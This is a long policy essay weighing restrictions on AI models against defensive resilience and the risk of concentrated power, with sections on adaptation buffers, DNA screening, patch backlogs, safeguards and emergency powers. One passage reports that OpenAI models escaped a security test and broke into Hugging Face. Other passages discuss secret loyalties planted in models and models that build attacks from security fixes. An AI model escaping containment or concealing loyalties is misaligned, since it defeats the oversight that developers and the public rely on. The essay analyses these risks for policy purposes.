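Toner wrote *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* partly in reply to Hendrycks and colleagues. Toner's argument depends on how quickly a fixed capability gets cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues report that training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth as much. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

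To keep the same ability from terrorists, a chip registry would therefore have to cover smaller and smaller buyers, eventually including homes and small offices, and inspectors would miss more chips.

Hendrycks and colleagues give reasons to restrict access, while Toner gives reasons to think restrictions will stop working. Both could be right, in which case some attacks would be hard to defend against and restrictions would only postpone them. That would make it more urgent to start building defenses early.

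Toner calls the time defenders have to prepare for a new kind of AI-assisted attack an adaptation buffer. It begins when developers' tests or forecasts give a clear warning that AI will soon help with a particular attack. For a while, only closely guarded frontier models can provide that help. The buffer ends when attackers can get the same help from a cheap or open-weight model.

Better forecasting and delayed open releases can both lengthen the buffer, which is the time defenders have to prepare before open models reach a dangerous ability. Suppose open models reach that ability six months after closed ones. If forecasters predict it nine months before the first closed model has it, defenders get 15 months. Delaying open releases by three months would give them 18. The delay requires someone to withhold a model, but better forecasting adds time without taking anything away from users.

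By early 2025, Toner thought the buffer had begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so. The warning may have been early, since the trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit to novices from mid-2025 models. But if the warning was right, nearly two years of the buffer have already passed.

Some supporters of nonproliferation may want much the same thing as Toner. In Toner's experience, many of them favor a delay of only a year or two, because they expect very fast progress and worry at least as much about AI escaping human control as about terrorists. They talk about terrorists because that sounds more respectable, and so appear to support permanent controls they don't want.

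### Three chances to limit the harm

Bernardi and colleagues describe harm from AI as a chain of five steps: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, an attacker uses it, the attack succeeds, and the damage grows. Limits on access act on the first two steps. Adaptation, as they call it, acts on the other three through *avoidance*, *defence* and *remedy*. The cyberattack examples below are theirs, and the biological ones apply the same scheme to measures that Toner and others suggest.

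| Type of measure | Attack on a power grid | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance makes the attempt harder or riskier | Agreements to track and prosecute attackers across borders | Screening orders for DNA |
| Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed | AI that finds and fixes flaws | Masks and other protective equipment |
| Remedy limits the damage afterward | Backup power for hospitals, drills for restarting the grid | Treatments and vaccines |

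No single layer of defense has to be close to perfect. If each of the three layers independently halved the expected harm, together they would remove seven-eighths of it. But the layers can fail together, because a hospital too poor to update its software may also lack a working generator.

Bernardi and colleagues want society to repeat a cycle of identifying risks, choosing responses, and checking whether they work. That check is often missing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current resilience efforts as "uneven and largely untested".

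### Does resilience need special powers?

Computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that protecting the public from AI misuse doesn't require extraordinary government measures. They call a measure more extraordinary the more it acts on harms that haven't happened, restricts people who didn't cause them, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The export ban on Fable 5 did all three. Paying a water company to replace its old software does only the first.

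Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from computer security. Programs that find software flaws faster than any person have been free for years. Defenders benefited because they had better access to the systems they were testing, and they also improved browsers, operating systems and updates. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the internet was less comfortable in its early days, when 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites.

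For biology, they recommend screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials. By their own test, requiring these measures would be somewhat extraordinary, because it would restrict honest scientists to prevent an attack that may never happen. But it would affect far fewer people than controls on general-purpose AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan also explain why governments neglect resilience. Building it requires Congress to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals, schools and utilities to act on the advice, and any of these steps can stall. Restricting a model may take only an order from the president, and many people find it satisfying that the burden falls on the companies that created the risk.

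This explanation is convincing, but it weakens their case. If the US government is bad at the work resilience requires, voters can't assume it will do that work just because restrictions are worse. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that relying on restrictions is even more dangerous, because a single breakthrough in cheap training could make them ineffective before society had other defenses ready.

### How long do defenses take?

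An adaptation buffer is useful only if defenders can finish some defenses before it ends. For hacking, the lag between closed and open models roughly measures the buffer. The other figures show how long some defenses have taken.

| What happened | Time |
|---|---|
| Open models caught up with closed ones at hacking (October 2026 estimate) | 6 to 7 months |
| Developers fixed a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found | 2 weeks on average |
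| Organizations fully fixed a flaw that attackers were known to exploit | 43 days (median) |
| A COVID-19 vaccine went from genetic sequence to first authorization | about 11 months |
| Half the world's people were then fully vaccinated | about 13 months more |
| US policy on DNA screening went from voluntary guidance to a planned rule for federally funded buyers | about 14 years |

The two-week figure comes from Anthropic's May update on Project Glasswing. The 43 days come from Verizon's study of more than 13,000 organizations, which Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) summarizes. They add up to about two months, well within the buffer for hacking.

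But that sum describes typical repairs, and many flaws are never repaired. Organizations in Verizon's study had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as exploited by attackers, down from 38% a year earlier. The median repair time had risen from 32 days to 43. CyberScoop notes that the figures are for 2025, so they predate this year's surge in flaws found by AI.

Attackers can also work backward from a fix to build an attack, as the test of GLM-5.3 on Firefox showed. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox security fixes, and the model built working attacks from eight of them. It also built working attacks from eight of 21 fixes for the core of Windows, without seeing the source code. Aspen Digital, a policy program of the Aspen Institute, cites a tracker in which the average time from public disclosure of a flaw to its first use in an attack is less than a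 day. A hospital that takes 43 days to install a fix could be exposed for six weeks.

IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* warns that finding flaws faster can make software less safe for a while. Giving defenders early access to a model works best if software owners install the resulting fixes before attackers get a similar model. If owners are still installing fixes after that, they have to install each new one before attackers exploit the flaw it repairs.

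### What did defenders do with their head start?

In 2026 defenders used their early access to find flaws much faster than anyone could fix them. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source maintainers, and 97 had known fixes, according to Openwall (2026). By November 2, Anthropic's totals were 5,087 flaws reported and 629 with known fixes. The share with known fixes had about doubled, to 12%, but the number without them had about tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

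Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take nearly four years even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The true backlog is probably smaller, because some reports are mistaken and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Companies fixed flaws in their own code much faster.

The flood of reports has also weakened bug bounties, one of the defenses that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend. Bounties pay outsiders to find flaws, which makes less sense when there are already more flaws than people can check. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*, backlogs led the cURL project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, and the bounty company HackerOne to close bounty programs. Paying people to write and test fixes would now help more than paying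 them to find flaws.

Restrictions on models can also hinder defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. When Hugging Face's staff investigated, the safeguards on leading closed models blocked their requests, so the staff ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines.

Aspen Digital concludes that the US government put more effort into restricting models than into helping vulnerable infrastructure. The government did tell civilian agencies which flaws to fix first, and in July it announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for coordinating work on software flaws. But it was unclear how Gold Eagle would help a small utility that learned of a flaw and couldn't afford to fix it.

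Overall, the evidence supports Toner's view that a delay is valuable only if defenders use the time, but there is less evidence that they will use it well.

### Why biology is harder

Even if all this is true of software, Hendrycks and colleagues could still be right about biology. COVID-19 shows why better AI might not close the gap. Moderna settled on its vaccine design two days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, so an AI that designs vaccines instantly would have saved two days. Testing and manufacturing took most of the next 11 months.

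A vaccine against a new pathogen is also hard to make before anyone knows what the pathogen is, so defenders will likely have to develop it after an attack, while the disease is spreading. The buffer before an attack is therefore useful mainly for general preparation, such as factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine, drugs that work against many viruses, and stocks of protective equipment.

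Suppose 100 people have caught a disease and the total doubles every week. After 14 weeks, about 1.6 million people will have caught it. If masks and early detection slow the doubling to every two weeks, the total will be 12,800. In 2021, the G7 countries backed a goal of producing vaccines within 100 days (about 14 weeks) of identifying a new threat. If the vaccine took 46 weeks, as in 2020, even the slower outbreak would reach more than 800 million people. Protective measures would then have to stop the outbreak from growing, not just slow it down.

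Known pathogens are easier to defend against because governments can prepare for them specifically. The US already stockpiles enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population. Toner's 2025 warning was about known pathogens, so this kind of preparation would help with the first danger, though many known viruses still have no vaccine or cure.

DNA screening is meant to stop an attack before it starts. A company that makes DNA to order compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and checks who the customer is. These checks are the same whether the buyer got instructions from a closed model, an open one or a textbook. But a buyer refused by most companies needs to find only one that doesn't check, and someone with a machine that makes DNA may not need a seller at all.

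Screening has been slow to spread. The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. President Biden's 2023 order on AI led to a 2024 framework that would require federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen. In May 2025, President Trump told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. Companies had been comparing sequences for years, so the delay was mostly political, and a determined government could probably move much faster.

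Public defenses can't yet replace limits on access in biology. Withholding a few dangerous abilities takes little away from most users, and even a year's delay could be valuable if governments use it to build up screening, equipment and vaccine factories. In hacking, many honest people need the same abilities and the delay is only months, so protection has to come mostly from defenses. Özcan and colleagues likewise want preparedness to reinforce the governance of AI models rather than replace it.

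The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes that the acceptable danger of an open release should depend on how much harm the receiving society can absorb. This makes sense for a single country. But anyone in the world can download published weights, so a release that the best-prepared country could withstand might be disastrous for the least prepared.

### If AI improves too quickly

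Toner concedes that the strategy could fail even if society faced only one new threat at a time. The buffer might be too short, or critical infrastructure too hard to overhaul. Someone might also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer because attackers would already have the weights.

Something like this has begun to happen. Aspen Digital reports that security researcher Niels Provos reproduced some of Mythos's findings with older Claude models that were already on sale. He used a *harness*, which is software that connects a model to tools and memory so that it can carry out long tasks. The startup Aisle says it has matched or beaten Mythos on some open-source code with widely available models, including open ones. A regulator who judged those models by what they could do at release would have underestimated them.

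Fast progress is a problem for restrictions too, since a rule written for last year's models may not cover this year's. Some defenses are less affected because they don't depend on predicting the attack. For example, a backup generator keeps a hospital running whether an AI, a person or a storm caused the grid to fail.

### Do defenses need gatekeepers?

Some resilience measures also give people power over others. A DNA company can refuse a scientist unfairly, and a government that keeps the list of approved buyers could use it against a university it dislikes. The danger is limited, because controlling who can buy a pathogen's genes does little to help someone take over a country. Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, replying to Chan in *AI risks from non-state actors*, also suggests "societal verification" of what top scientists are doing. Depending on how it worked, this could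 mean watching people rather than checking orders, and surveillance would be much easier to abuse.

Disease surveillance raises the same problem. In June 2022, officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou turned the COVID health codes of more than 1,300 bank customers red, which restricted their movements. Many of them had been trying to get their frozen savings back, and some had planned to protest. Testing a city's sewage can reveal an outbreak without identifying anyone, so governments should prefer it where it works. Tracing individual patients may still be necessary, but it needs a legal limit on who can use the records and a date for deleting them.

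Defensive AI can concentrate power if it reaches the largest organizations first, as Mythos did. Many infrastructure operators lack the money or expertise to use such tools, according to IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes a similar gap between the few governments that had access to the strongest models and the rest of the world.

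Equal access to AI would not give all defenders equal protection either. CNAS, a security think tank, warned in 2025 that running the best AI may become so expensive that defenders can't afford to check all their systems, while an attacker can examine just one part. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* proposes money, technical help and open-source tools for water systems and electric utilities. No one can cut a utility off from open-source tools, but someone still has to decide who gets the money.

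Other defenses hardly need anyone to decide who can use AI. Software companies can ship products with secure settings on by default and require a second proof of identity at login. Anthropic recommends such steps in its May update because they help even when a particular fix is late. Households can keep masks, offices can filter their air, and water companies can practice running their pumps by hand. A government might have to buy the equipment or set a minimum standard, but it wouldn't need to know what anyone asks an AI.

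These measures won't stop every attack. A second login check doesn't help against a flaw that lets an attacker skip the login, and masks only help people who wear them. But these defenses remain useful when a better model appears, and they give a future government little to abuse. Officials can therefore fund them without first settling the argument over restricting AI.

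## Where can safeguards reconcile the two aims, and where can they not?

Most measures against misuse, unlike backup generators and vaccine factories, give someone control over AI. Their supporters usually promise safeguards against abuse of that control. Good safeguards can make a restriction much less dangerous, but they don't always remove the conflict between reducing misuse and avoiding concentrated power.

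A *bridging policy* lowers one of the two risks, compared with the status quo, without raising the other. A policy that greatly reduces misuse but slightly raises the risk of concentrated power does not qualify, even if nearly everyone would accept the tradeoff.

Whether a safeguard passes the test also depends on the powers the government already has. US officials already hold back models under secret criteria, so making them publish general criteria would limit favoritism without helping attackers. Where a government has no such power, a new law with the same criteria would fail the test because it would create the power to block models.

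If tighter security at an AI company keeps out thieves and ordinary employees but exempts the chief executive, it makes misuse less likely but a secret loyalty in the model easier to hide. *AI-Enabled Coups* suggests having several people review all the code that goes into a model and taking a digital fingerprint of the finished weights. If several organizations keep the fingerprint, any of them can later check whether someone has altered the model. Security that binds executives in this way lowers the risks of both misuse and secret loyalties.

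The two aims are easiest to reconcile when an ability contributes to only one of the risks. Political strategy and persuasion could help a leader with sole access to the best AI, but they are of little use to a bioterrorist. *AI-Enabled Coups* therefore recommends making such abilities public where possible, and describes catastrophic consequences from doing so as unlikely. Instructions for making a virus are far more useful to a terrorist than to a politician, so a company can refuse to give them with little effect on who holds power. Hacking is a harder case because the same skill can shut down a power grid or take over an army's robots. General-purpose models are harder still because they combine all these abilities.

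### A break-even calculation

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a restriction cuts the yearly chance of a misuse catastrophe from 2% to 1% but raises the yearly chance of entrenched rule, by a government or company that nobody can remove, from 0.5% to 1%. Safeguards would make the restriction a little less effective but much harder to abuse.

| | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
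| Fall in the chance of a misuse catastrophe | 1 point | 0.8 points |
| Rise in the chance of entrenched rule | 0.5 points | 0.1 points |
| The restriction pays if entrenched rule is less than | 2 times as bad | 8 times as bad |

The last row is the first row divided by the second. Someone who thinks entrenched rule is five times as bad as a misuse catastrophe would accept the restriction only with safeguards, and someone who thinks it is ten times as bad would reject it either way. The safeguards narrow the disagreement, but even with them the restriction isn't a bridging policy, because it still raises the chance of entrenched rule by 0.1 points.

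Adding the safeguards to a plain restriction that is already in force also fails the test, because they raise the chance of a misuse catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points. Someone who thinks entrenched rule is less than half as bad as a misuse catastrophe would do better with the plain restriction alone.

The break-even figure is most sensitive to the smallest number in the calculation, the 0.1-point increase in the chance of entrenched rule under the restriction with safeguards, which is also the hardest to estimate. If the increase were 0.4 points instead, the break-even figure would fall from eight to two. A leader might also remove the safeguards and keep the restriction. If there were an even chance of that, the figure would fall from eight to three.

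### Could a leader remove the safeguards?

Giving several independent organizations access to a powerful model makes it harder for one group to use an advantage that nobody else can match. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends giving trusted outsiders, such as auditors and politicians from several parties, the same access as the head of state and the company's executives. Where that is too dangerous, it recommends at least letting them see how those leaders use the model.

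But each extra holder is another possible source of a leak, as in the earlier example with one to 1,000 holders. For hacking, though, extra holders can also reduce misuse if they are defenders. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) warns that very tight restrictions can leave defenders without the newest tools while leading states advance quickly, and can exclude small security companies and independent researchers.

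Whoever controls access can refuse to widen it. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), the US government opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to more companies.

A public alternative would depend less on the goodwill of AI companies. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) proposes a research commons, funded by public and philanthropic money, where scientists could work near the frontier without joining a private lab. Konwinski concedes that it couldn't match the largest labs' budgets. It would also face the same choice as those labs whenever it built a dangerous model. Publishing the weights would help attackers, while withholding them would make the commons another gatekeeper, although it would have no product to protect.

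Requiring approval from more than one body stops a lone official from shutting down a rival's chips, or a lone executive from removing a model's safeguards. Gomes compares this to permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons that require several authorized people to agree. Requiring several approvals also slows the response to a real attack. If a cryptographic lock enforces the requirement, no single member of these bodies can easily remove it, but a president who can replace the members can appoint people who will approve.

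Independent review and appeal guard against favoritism and revenge, but they sometimes let a dangerous model or user through because reviewers make mistakes. Making reviewers independent has also become harder in the US. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that on June 29 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The president can probably now fire members of dozens of similar commissions in the same way, though the Court protected the governors of the Federal Reserve in a separate case. An AI appeals board that gave companies binding orders would probably not get the protection the governors have.

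Congress could still require a quorum, or a supermajority large enough to need a vote from the minority party. The Congressional Research Service notes that such rules can leave an agency slow or unable to act. Who benefits depends on how Congress writes the law. If a company needs the board's approval to lift a ban, a president can keep the ban in place by firing enough members, but if officials need the board's approval to continue the ban, those firings end it. The second design is much safer against abuse, but a vacancy could end the ban on a dangerous model. Federal judges are a better choice for the final decision, since a president can't fire them.

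### What happens when a power expires?

Automatic expiry is meant to stop an emergency power from outlasting the emergency. But protection can then lapse while the danger remains, perhaps because legislators disagree about something else. An American surveillance law illustrates this.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let US agencies make communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. Some of those messages are to or from Americans, so critics want agencies to get a warrant before searching for Americans' data. The law expired on June 12, 2026, after Congress missed the deadline to renew it. States Newsroom's *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump* (2026) links the missed deadline to distrust of the president's actions on national security.

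The collection continued anyway because a special court had approved another year of it in March. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that the law allows collection until that approval runs out. Collection could therefore continue for about nine months after the power expired. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), companies might try to stop complying and argue that nobody could compel them.

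Expiry still gave Congress some leverage, because intelligence leaders had to ask it in November to restore the law, and critics could demand the warrant rule in return. But Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports that some Democrats wanted to revive the program through the annual defense bill, even though their party's incoming majority would probably reform it. Congress feels obliged to pass that bill, so adding the program to it could avoid a separate debate.

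If an AI law has an expiry date, any orders that officials issue under it should expire on that date too. The law could also require a separate vote on renewal, though a later Congress could override that requirement. Expiry is an effective check on a president only when the president lacks a majority in Congress.

### Limits on the government's own AI

Limits on how a government uses AI usually reduce protection against misuse the least, because they restrict officials without weakening controls on attackers, such as someone trying to make a virus. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes banning fully autonomous weapons from domestic use and letting judges or a legal review panel switch such weapons off. *AI-Enabled Coups* also recommends that the military buy its AI from several independent developers, so that a secret loyalty built into one developer's AI couldn't spread through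 all its weapons.

Other limits involve larger tradeoffs. Amodei wants to stop agencies from buying bulk data about Americans, which would make mass surveillance harder but might also make it harder to find a terrorist cell. He also thinks anyone facing government action, such as a lawsuit, should have AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. If the government used an unreleased model that could also hack, giving it to every defendant would be reckless. A version that gave legal advice but refused to hack would avoid most of this problem.

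These limits are also the easiest for a government to evade, because it would have to enforce them against itself. *AI-Enabled Coups* suggests contracts may help, since a government can't rewrite an AI company's terms on its own. The Pentagon couldn't do so in its dispute with Anthropic, but it could punish the company and buy from someone else. Contract terms are therefore a weak limit unless other suppliers insist on similar ones. A physical off switch is harder to remove, but a foreign enemy who stole its key could disable the army.

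In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose a broad system of checks and balances for AI and acknowledge that it relies on the institutions of liberal democracies. Most of these safeguards rely on the same institutions. For instance, training AI to obey the law offers little protection if a dictator writes the law.

A safeguard that a determined leader could remove may still be useful. *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that many people would try to seize power only if they saw an easy opportunity, and that other powerful people would resist the removal of protections that benefit them. A leader who has to dismantle several protections in public also gives others more warning.

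### Which measures pass the test?

The table sorts the main measures by how well safeguards resolve the conflict. *Reconciled* means the measure passes the strict test. *Narrowed* means safeguards make the measure acceptable to more people, but one risk still rises. *Unresolved* means even the best available safeguards leave a large risk on one side. The ratings assume a country that has none of these measures yet.

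| Measure | Outcome | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Security that binds executives as well as outsiders | Reconciled | Makes both theft and secret loyalties harder |
| Repairing software, screening DNA orders, stocking masks | Reconciled | Weakens attacks without giving anyone control over AI |
| Audits for secret loyalties, and a ban on autonomous weapons at home | Reconciled | Restrains leaders without helping attackers |
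| Identity checks for a few dangerous abilities, with an outside appeal | Narrowed | The company still makes the first decision |
| Monitoring, with several bodies controlling access to the records | Narrowed | Private conversations remain in someone's files |
| Mandatory tests, with a deadline for officials to object | Narrowed | Officials can still block a model for a bad reason |
| A few months' delay for dangerous open weights | Narrowed | Closed developers keep a longer lead |
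| Chip checks that reveal only the country | Narrowed | They strengthen export controls, which governments can use as leverage |
| A permanent ban on the most capable open weights | Unresolved | The best models stay with a few companies |
| A single national AI project | Unresolved | No domestic rival could expose or resist its leaders |
| Worldwide control of frontier AI | Unresolved | Nobody would be outside the controller's reach |

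Some of these outcomes depend on the starting point. In the US, for example, replacing the current secret review with published tests that have a deadline might reduce the risks of both misuse and concentrated power.

The two aims are hardest to reconcile when a restriction has to be permanent, immediate or worldwide, or when the people enforcing it are the danger. Openness creates a similar problem when a release is irreversible.

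### A release that nobody can take back

If an open-weight model could guide a novice through making a contagious virus that has no treatment, one user among millions could start a pandemic, and a vaccine would take months.

The weights that could help someone make a virus also contain everything else the model can do. Withholding them therefore denies hospitals, small companies and poorer countries a strong model that no one could take away from them. Supporters of openness can object to this without claiming that the public should be able to make viruses.

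Most of this disagreement is about facts, such as how much the model adds to what an attacker can already do, and whether the developer can remove the dangerous knowledge before releasing the model. Removal may be easier for biology than it was for Moonshot with hacking. If removal works, both sides could get most of what they want.

If removal failed and independent tests showed that the model gave novices a lot of help, the case for withholding the weights would be very strong, because the developer could still publish them later but nobody could recall them after release. People would still face the moral question of how much risk of mass death to accept in order to spread power more widely, but few would accept much from a model this dangerous.

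### Control of something that keeps getting cheaper

A mistaken delay can be corrected later, which is a good argument for waiting but a weaker one for a permanent ban. Supporters of lasting control can reply that the virus will be just as deadly in ten years, and that every year without an attack is worth having.

Governments could also give up control too early. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that they could lose the ability to restrain AI, even if everyone later agreed that it should be restrained. Nobody knows how widely AI hardware can spread before that happens, and governments might recognize the threshold only after crossing it. This argument supports keeping the ability to restrict AI, but not restricting it forever. It also mostly concerns dangerous AI development rather than terrorists using existing models.

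The argument for ending control is that its benefit shrinks while the power it concentrates remains. Suppose the benefit in the break-even calculation halves every year because attackers find other ways to get the capability, while the added risk of entrenched rule stays the same. Without safeguards, the restriction is worthwhile in the first year if entrenched rule is less than twice as bad as a misuse catastrophe. By the third year, it is worthwhile only if entrenched rule is less than half as bad. With safeguards, the threshold doesn't fall to half until the fifth year.

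Governments could try to preserve the benefit by inspecting more and more people. Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on whether society can build adequate defenses before the control stops working. It also depends on a moral judgment about how much intrusion everyone should accept to stop a few people. An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider both, but it can't create a good option if the law expires before the defenses are ready.

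### Enforcement by the government people fear

Voluntary rules are weak against a company that wants to ignore them. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that an agreement among the leading labs doesn't bind them. It recommends several partly independent centers of control that watch one another, including customers who refuse to buy from a lab that won't answer their questions. Refusing to buy can influence a company that needs customers, but it does little against a terrorist or a president. Only a government can force a reckless company to withdraw a model.

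AI companies disagree about how much power to give officials. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) contrasts a proposal by OpenAI, under which the evaluator couldn't stop a model's release, with one by Anthropic, under which the government could block or reverse a release. OpenAI's version gives officials less power to abuse, but it would let a company release a model that had failed its evaluation.

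Anthropic would limit the blocking power to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. Quartz (2026) reports that the proposal would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and only if their developers have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion on research. It would therefore miss a small company's specialized model for designing viruses. A hostile official could still describe almost any capable model as a hacking risk.

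Amodei also wants protection against political favoritism, and worries that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of very capable AI. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes more specific limits on a different power, collecting reports from AI developers. Officials would collect as little data as possible and use it only for stated purposes, with oversight boards and expiry dates as further checks. These rules would restrain an ordinary official, but they would be much weaker against a president who can replace the board and nearly useless against one who ignores the courts.

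The factual disagreement is about how likely a particular government is to abuse the power, and whether courts, legislators and the public would stop it. People can agree on those chances and still disagree about the policy. Some would judge the policy only by how many people suffer, while others think it is worse for a government to oppress its own citizens than to fail to stop a terrorist.

A useful check is whether a law's supporters would still want it if their opponents won the next election. *AI-Enabled Coups* similarly argues that even powerful leaders should want protections while nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power. This argument is less persuasive to a leader who already expects to win.

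### Emergencies too fast for review

An AI-assisted attack could spread through hospital computers in hours, and patients could die if an official had to wait for a panel's approval before blocking the model behind it. But an official who can block models without approval could treat a political dispute as an emergency.

One compromise is a temporary ban that needs a judge's approval to continue. US intelligence law similarly lets the attorney general approve urgent surveillance first and then apply to a court within seven days. But a later review can't undo everything. If officials used the emergency to seize a rival's weights or chips, a ruling a week later might be too late to matter.

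Emergency powers should therefore let officials pause a model but not take it over. The pause should cover the government's own use of the model, except for work to stop the attack. Otherwise the pause would give the government exclusive access. This is a realistic concern, because US agencies were among the first users to regain access to Mythos in June.

Even a short pause could help a coup if it disabled the AI that journalists and the opposition relied on. Supporters of emergency powers have to believe that real emergencies will be common or severe enough to outweigh the false ones. There is little evidence on that yet, and people disagree about whether it would be worse to miss a real emergency or act on a false one. The conflict is smaller for biological attacks, because making a virus usually takes long enough for officials to consult a judge first.

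### Models that only a worldwide rule could stop

A national ban on open-weight models does little to prevent misuse when the best ones come from another country. The argument for a worldwide ban is that a single country outside it could supply attackers everywhere. But enforcing it would require giving someone the authority to inspect and shut down data centers in every country. If that authority became oppressive, no country would be free to resist it or shelter its critics.

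A worldwide ban would also do the most harm in countries with little AI hardware. Gomes cites research that found public cloud data centers in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the type of chips AI needs. People elsewhere can download a small open model and adapt it to the computers they have. Without open weights, they would depend much more on foreign companies.

Gomes proposes to avoid this choice by letting weights circulate and building rules into chips. Large training runs would leave a signed record. The most capable models would run only on approved installations, and chips would lose some functions if they failed to check in. To prevent abuse, several parties would have to authorize each shutdown, and auditors could examine a log of every decision. The rules would expire unless governments renewed them, and civil society groups would have formal seats in the oversight system.

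This could help expose a secret frontier project, and it would make the controls harder to abuse than if one government held them. But it doesn't reconcile the two aims, because the plan still restricts the strongest open models to approved installations instead of letting anyone download and run them.

It would also miss much misuse. Gomes acknowledges that older chips would remain outside the system for years, and a criminal might need only a few. A record of how much computing someone used doesn't show whether the resulting model can help make a virus. Gomes also accepts that governments could turn the controls against researchers, companies or political opponents. Requiring several governments to agree would keep one from doing this alone, but it wouldn't protect critics whom all of them want to silence.

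*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) applies similar technology to the balance of power between countries. Chips could enforce limits that stop any country from getting too far ahead in AI, or countries could veto new kinds of training runs. According to the paper, even equally good AI across countries wouldn't prevent every dangerous shift in power. It could still make it harder for one country to dominate the others, but it would do little for people whose own government is the threat, since two dictatorships with equally good AI could each use it against their citizens.

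A worldwide rule is possible only if China and the US would both accept it and inspectors could catch cheating. Whether it is desirable depends on how much people fear an authority with no outside rival compared with an attack that only such an authority could prevent. Without an agreement, each country has to rely mainly on its own defenses.
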